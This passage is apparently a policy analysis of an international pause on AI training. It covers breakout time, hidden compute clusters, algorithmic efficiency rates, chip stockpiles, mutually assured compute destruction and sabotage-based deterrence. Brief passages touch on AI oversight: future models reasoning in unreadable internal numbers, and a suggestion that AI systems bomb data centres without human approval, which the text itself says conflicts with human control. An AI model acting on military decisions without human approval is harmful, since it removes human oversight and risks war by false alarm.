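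If the first ceiling on the size of training runs were set above any planned run, it would stop nothing at first. The two governments could test whether declarations and inspections worked before either country gave up a model it wanted to train. They could then lower the ceiling in stages, with Washington relaxing export controls as China opened more sites to inspection.

Following this order could take several years, and Plan A raises the concern that AI may not leave that much time. McGuire thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly all that present relations allow. But each government can build and test prototypes of the verification equipment at home without waiting for relations to improve.

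### If a deal comes before the equipment is ready

After a major accident, the two presidents might want to stop training within weeks. AI Futures Project expects that an unprepared halt would temporarily shut down most AI chips, and the presidents might have to accept that.

If both countries switched off 80% of their chips, American companies would shut down 12 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies 2.2 million, on the earlier assumption that the United States has about 15 million and China 2.8 million. The United States would give up far more computing and probably far more revenue. Washington might ask for equal numbers instead, but China does not have 12 million to switch off.

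The remaining chips would still need supervision, because American companies would have 3 million H100-equivalents running, enough to train a model larger than any before. The governments would have to put the working chips in a few data centres, station inspectors there and give priority to hospitals, emergency services and other essential users. Inspectors could cut and seal the power connections at the closed sites. Intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared chips, which the Institute for Progress already expects them to do if a deal comes early.

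Each data centre could reopen once engineers had converted it to inference and both sides had tested the conversion. Plan A assumes that the equipment would still need one or two years of development. Few businesses that rely on AI could wait that long, and pressure to abandon the pause would grow every month. The governments might be able to reopen the first sites within weeks if they had already tested a retrofit together and stored enough equipment for their largest sites.

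## What happens if one side breaks out, or when the pause ends?

Breakout time is how long a government that cheats on a pause, or openly leaves it, would need to reach the capability the pause is meant to prevent. Arms-control negotiators use the same measure for nuclear weapons. They designed the 2015 agreement with Iran to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond. Breakout time for AI is much less certain, because nobody knows how much computing or research a dangerous model would take.

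### Why a later freeze leaves less time

The closer existing models are to a dangerous capability, the fewer improvements a cheating government still has to make, and the more those models can help it make them. As an invented example, suppose developers are three improvements away, the first takes 12 months, and each improved model halves the time needed for the next. The breakout time would be 21 months (12 + 6 + 3) if training stopped now, nine months if it stopped after the first improvement, and three months if it stopped after the second.

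A government that broke out could copy one of its companies' best models to a hidden site and continue training from there, because a pause that allows inference leaves those models in use. Deleting the newest weights would lengthen the breakout time, but customers would lose the models they were using. Negotiators would also need a wide margin for error. If they want a year's warning and their estimate of the breakout time could be three times too long, they have to aim for an estimate of three years.

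### How soon could a hidden cluster catch up?

Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Suppose a hidden cluster has a share *s* of the computing behind the frozen frontier model, and training becomes *g* times as efficient each year. The cluster could repeat the frontier run, in the same number of months as the original, after:

*t* = ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln(*g*) years

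With 1% of the computing, the cluster has to wait until training is 100 times as efficient:

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year

ln(100) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years if it grows sixfold

Matching the frontier would only give the cheating government a model like those already in use. The last column of the table shows how long the government would need to match a run ten times as large.

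| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to match the frontier | Years to match a run ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 20 times | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A share of 1% may be too low, because a single training run uses only some of a country's chips. If inspectors missed 1.5% of China's stock, those 42,000 H100-equivalents would equal roughly 14–21% of the chips used to train GPT-6 Astra, based on the earlier estimates. With a 15% share, the wait falls to 1.7 years if efficiency triples each year and to about one year if it grows sixfold each year.

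### How fast does training become more efficient?

The published rates differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found gains of roughly 2–6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that closely agree that the computing needed halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three to four times a year. One of the three, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the cost of running open models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

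*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the other extreme. It compares the computing used to train models with their scores on an index of tests to estimate how quickly the computing needed to reach each level of ability has fallen. The weighted average across the levels is a 60-fold fall per year, and the median is 16-fold. Its forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

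Estimates of how much models improve each year on a fixed training budget can vary widely, even when they come from a single dataset. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) produced estimates ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units per year on its scale of ability.

MIRI's higher figures describe how cheaply developers reach a level that someone else has already reached, as a hidden project would try to do. But past latecomers could learn from newer models and recent publications, and a hidden project would have less to copy if everyone else had stopped.

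If gains continued long enough, limits on computing would stop working altogether. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows whether gains can continue that far.

### Would the pause itself slow these gains?

Some of the measured progress may come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that certain methods help much more at large scale. The transformer's advantage over the design it replaced, for example, grows as developers use more computing. As training runs grow each year, efficiency measured against that older design rises even if nobody has invented anything since. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if computing had not grown.

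If this is right, a pause would slow efficiency gains by stopping training runs from growing. A small hidden cluster would also benefit less from methods that work best at large scale. The estimates of 4.2 and 2.6 years would then be too short.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a similar conclusion, starting from the observation that computing and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on computing also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in computing means slower growth in ability. But the model assumes there is no feedback loop in which AI improves itself through software alone, so it can't show how much research existing AI systems could do during a pause. They also describe their experimental evidence as limited.

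Existing models could keep looking for better algorithms, because many useful experiments need only a few chips. METR (2026) tested this in July on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. A further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR spent more than $10,000 on AI agents and estimated that they could usefully spend only $0–3,000 on such a problem, a measure it calls their "expenditure horizon". The result suggests that those agents were poor substitutes for human researchers, but METR called the runs preliminary. METR later found that AI help had nearly doubled the rate of improvement at Anthropic, which covers far more than one small model.

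Governments could ban research on more efficient training. Barnett and colleagues also propose that developers instruct their models not to help with such research, and see no technological hurdle to doing so. But a government that held the weights could remove the instruction through further training, so it would mainly restrain ordinary customers.

### What happens to the chips that accumulate?

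If factories keep making AI chips during a pause, developers can resume training on a much larger scale when it ends. Under AI 2040's Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares these chips to kindling stacked around a city that is trying to keep out a fire.

The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing would make this process about five times as fast. Forethought applies that estimate to the growth in Plan A:

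100-fold growth: 5² = 25 times as fast

10,000-fold growth: 5⁴ = 625 times as fast

A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These figures assume that the same relationship holds across a 10,000-fold increase, which nobody has tested. Kokotajlo gives a less extreme example in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, in which a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be about one month from it in 2033.

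More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to attempt this. Companies would publish even the algorithms that the governments then banned, so a government that left the deal could start using all of them at once.

Whether the accumulated chips make a pause worse than no pause depends on how dangerous AI would be without one. Forethought argues that if AI were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, faster progress after a failed deal could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the chips accumulated during a pause could make that explosion possible.

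### Stop making chips, or limit what they can do?

Barnett and colleagues propose a moratorium on producing new AI chips. In July 2025 they cited forecasts that AI computing would grow tenfold in two years and 100-fold by 2030. They think rival states could easily verify that factories had stopped, and that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips. A delay of decades seems optimistic now that the stock of chips is so much larger. They acknowledge that the effect depends on how soon the moratorium starts.

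Forethought tentatively prefers to stop the growth in chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could permit more chips later, but few would agree to destroy chips that their economies depended on. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative. His main objection is that governments can dismantle a data centre but can't make researchers forget an algorithm. Better algorithms are also more likely to leak to hidden projects.

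Extra chips could also make it practical to use safer but less efficient AI. Today's models often reason in text that people can read. Future models might reason in internal numbers that people can't follow, because that takes less computing. Even if readable reasoning needed ten times as much computing, a world with plenty of chips could still use it.

If the accumulated chips were converted to inference, a government that left the agreement could undo the conversion and train on all of them. Chips that can only run inference would prevent that, but a large stock of them could still speed up AI research.

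### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A lets the stock of chips grow but gives each government a way to destroy the other's new data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the chips they had added since it began and return to roughly their earlier positions.

Under the plan, new American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. In case someone defeated the codes, each country would also build its new data centres where the other could seize them, with Mongolia hosting American chips and Canada hosting Chinese ones. Kokotajlo would accept other hosts if Canada or Mongolia refused. He expects that data centre staff would destroy the chips before the other side's troops could capture them.

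A government considering cheating would know that it could lose the chips it needed. Its rival would expect retaliation for destroying data centres, so it would have good reason not to do so over an ordinary trade dispute. Kokotajlo wants the consequences to be severe enough that governments destroy data centres only when they fear something worse, such as losing their independence to a rival with superintelligence.

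Forethought doubts that the threat would work. The rival would have to notice the violation and act within hours or days. By then, the cheating government might have disabled the codes, sent troops to defend the data centres and copied its new model elsewhere. A third power makes this harder. If Europe put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach.

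The more serious problem is that a government might not carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear first strike could also stop a government from destroying a cheater's data centres. Under Plan A, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to keep the cheater from quickly rebuilding, and Forethought thinks these would make up most of the physical economy. China would have another reason to hesitate, because mutual destruction would weaken its relative position. In 2040 it would have a little over half as much computing as the United States, but afterwards it would have only a tenth as much, because each country would keep a reserve based on what it owned before the deal.

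Forethought suggests, as one remedy, having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then start a war. Automating the decision would also contradict the understanding on human control of major military actions that Bessent described in November. Kokotajlo acknowledges that even his version, in which people make the decision, could lead to a world war.

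### How else could a government respond?

The simplest response to a breach is to resume training. AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent during an American pause. Under a bilateral agreement, the compliant government would usually have far more computing power available than a hidden project. Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the large declared data centres could do it much faster, perhaps in a few months. The threat of resuming should discourage cheating, but carrying it out would restart the race the pause was meant to stop.

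Trade penalties do less damage than destroying data centres, and governments can reverse them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes sanctions and visa bans, and Kokotajlo mentions tariffs and tighter export controls for disputes that do not justify that step. These penalties suit a late report or a refused inspection. They would probably work too slowly to stop a training run that could finish in a few months, and they would not remove the finished model.

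Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking sole control of the most powerful AI. Under their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a state that tried would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals could begin by secretly degrading the project's training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Unlike mutually assured compute destruction, MAIM does not require the two governments to agree in advance on what each may destroy.

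MAIM depends on a state finding its rival's project in time. Large declared clusters are the easiest to attack, but inspectors could already see a violation there. A government planning to cheat would have more reason to scatter its chips or put them underground. Secret sabotage may also fail as a warning, because training runs often break down for ordinary reasons. The target might never realise that its rival had acted, or might blame the rival for its own engineers' mistake.

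The other danger is escalation. The target of a cyberattack might retaliate against a power grid, and a missile strike on a data centre near a city would be an act of war. If the evidence was wrong, the attacker would have started a conflict over chips that were running permitted inference. Sabotage therefore seems defensible only as a last resort, after the accused government has missed a short deadline to admit inspectors or stop the run.

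### When could training resume?

A fixed end date, like the six months in the 2023 open letter, is easy to check. But it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and it lets companies know how long to stockpile data and methods. The proposals for a longer pause would therefore make its end depend on safety.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restrictions that would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Each country would have a veto, so neither could legally end the pause without the other's consent.

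AI Futures Project sees a halt by the United States alone as a stopgap, so training could resume much earlier, as soon as other rules were ready. If the government set the limit on risk, outside assessors would judge whether a company could advance. The government would average their risk estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same for every company. It could tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules, or relax it if China sped up.

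Plan A sets a harder condition for moving beyond AI at the level of top human experts. Developers would first have to make models at that level honest and cooperative, then use them to work out how to control more powerful ones. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators would approve something dangerous by mistake. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

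He describes how such a mistake might happen. After several years of pause, the United States elects a president who strongly favours AI. Researchers have made real progress on safety, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments doubt this, but not strongly enough to destroy data centres and wreck their own economies. The United States goes ahead, and everyone else has to hope the companies are right.

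An agreement could make this less likely by requiring assessors chosen by both governments to approve the evidence before any company resumed training. It could also limit the size of the first new runs. If the stock of chips had grown tenfold during the pause, a ceiling on training runs that tripled each year would spread that increase over about two years. Inspectors could use that time to test each new generation of models before companies trained the next.
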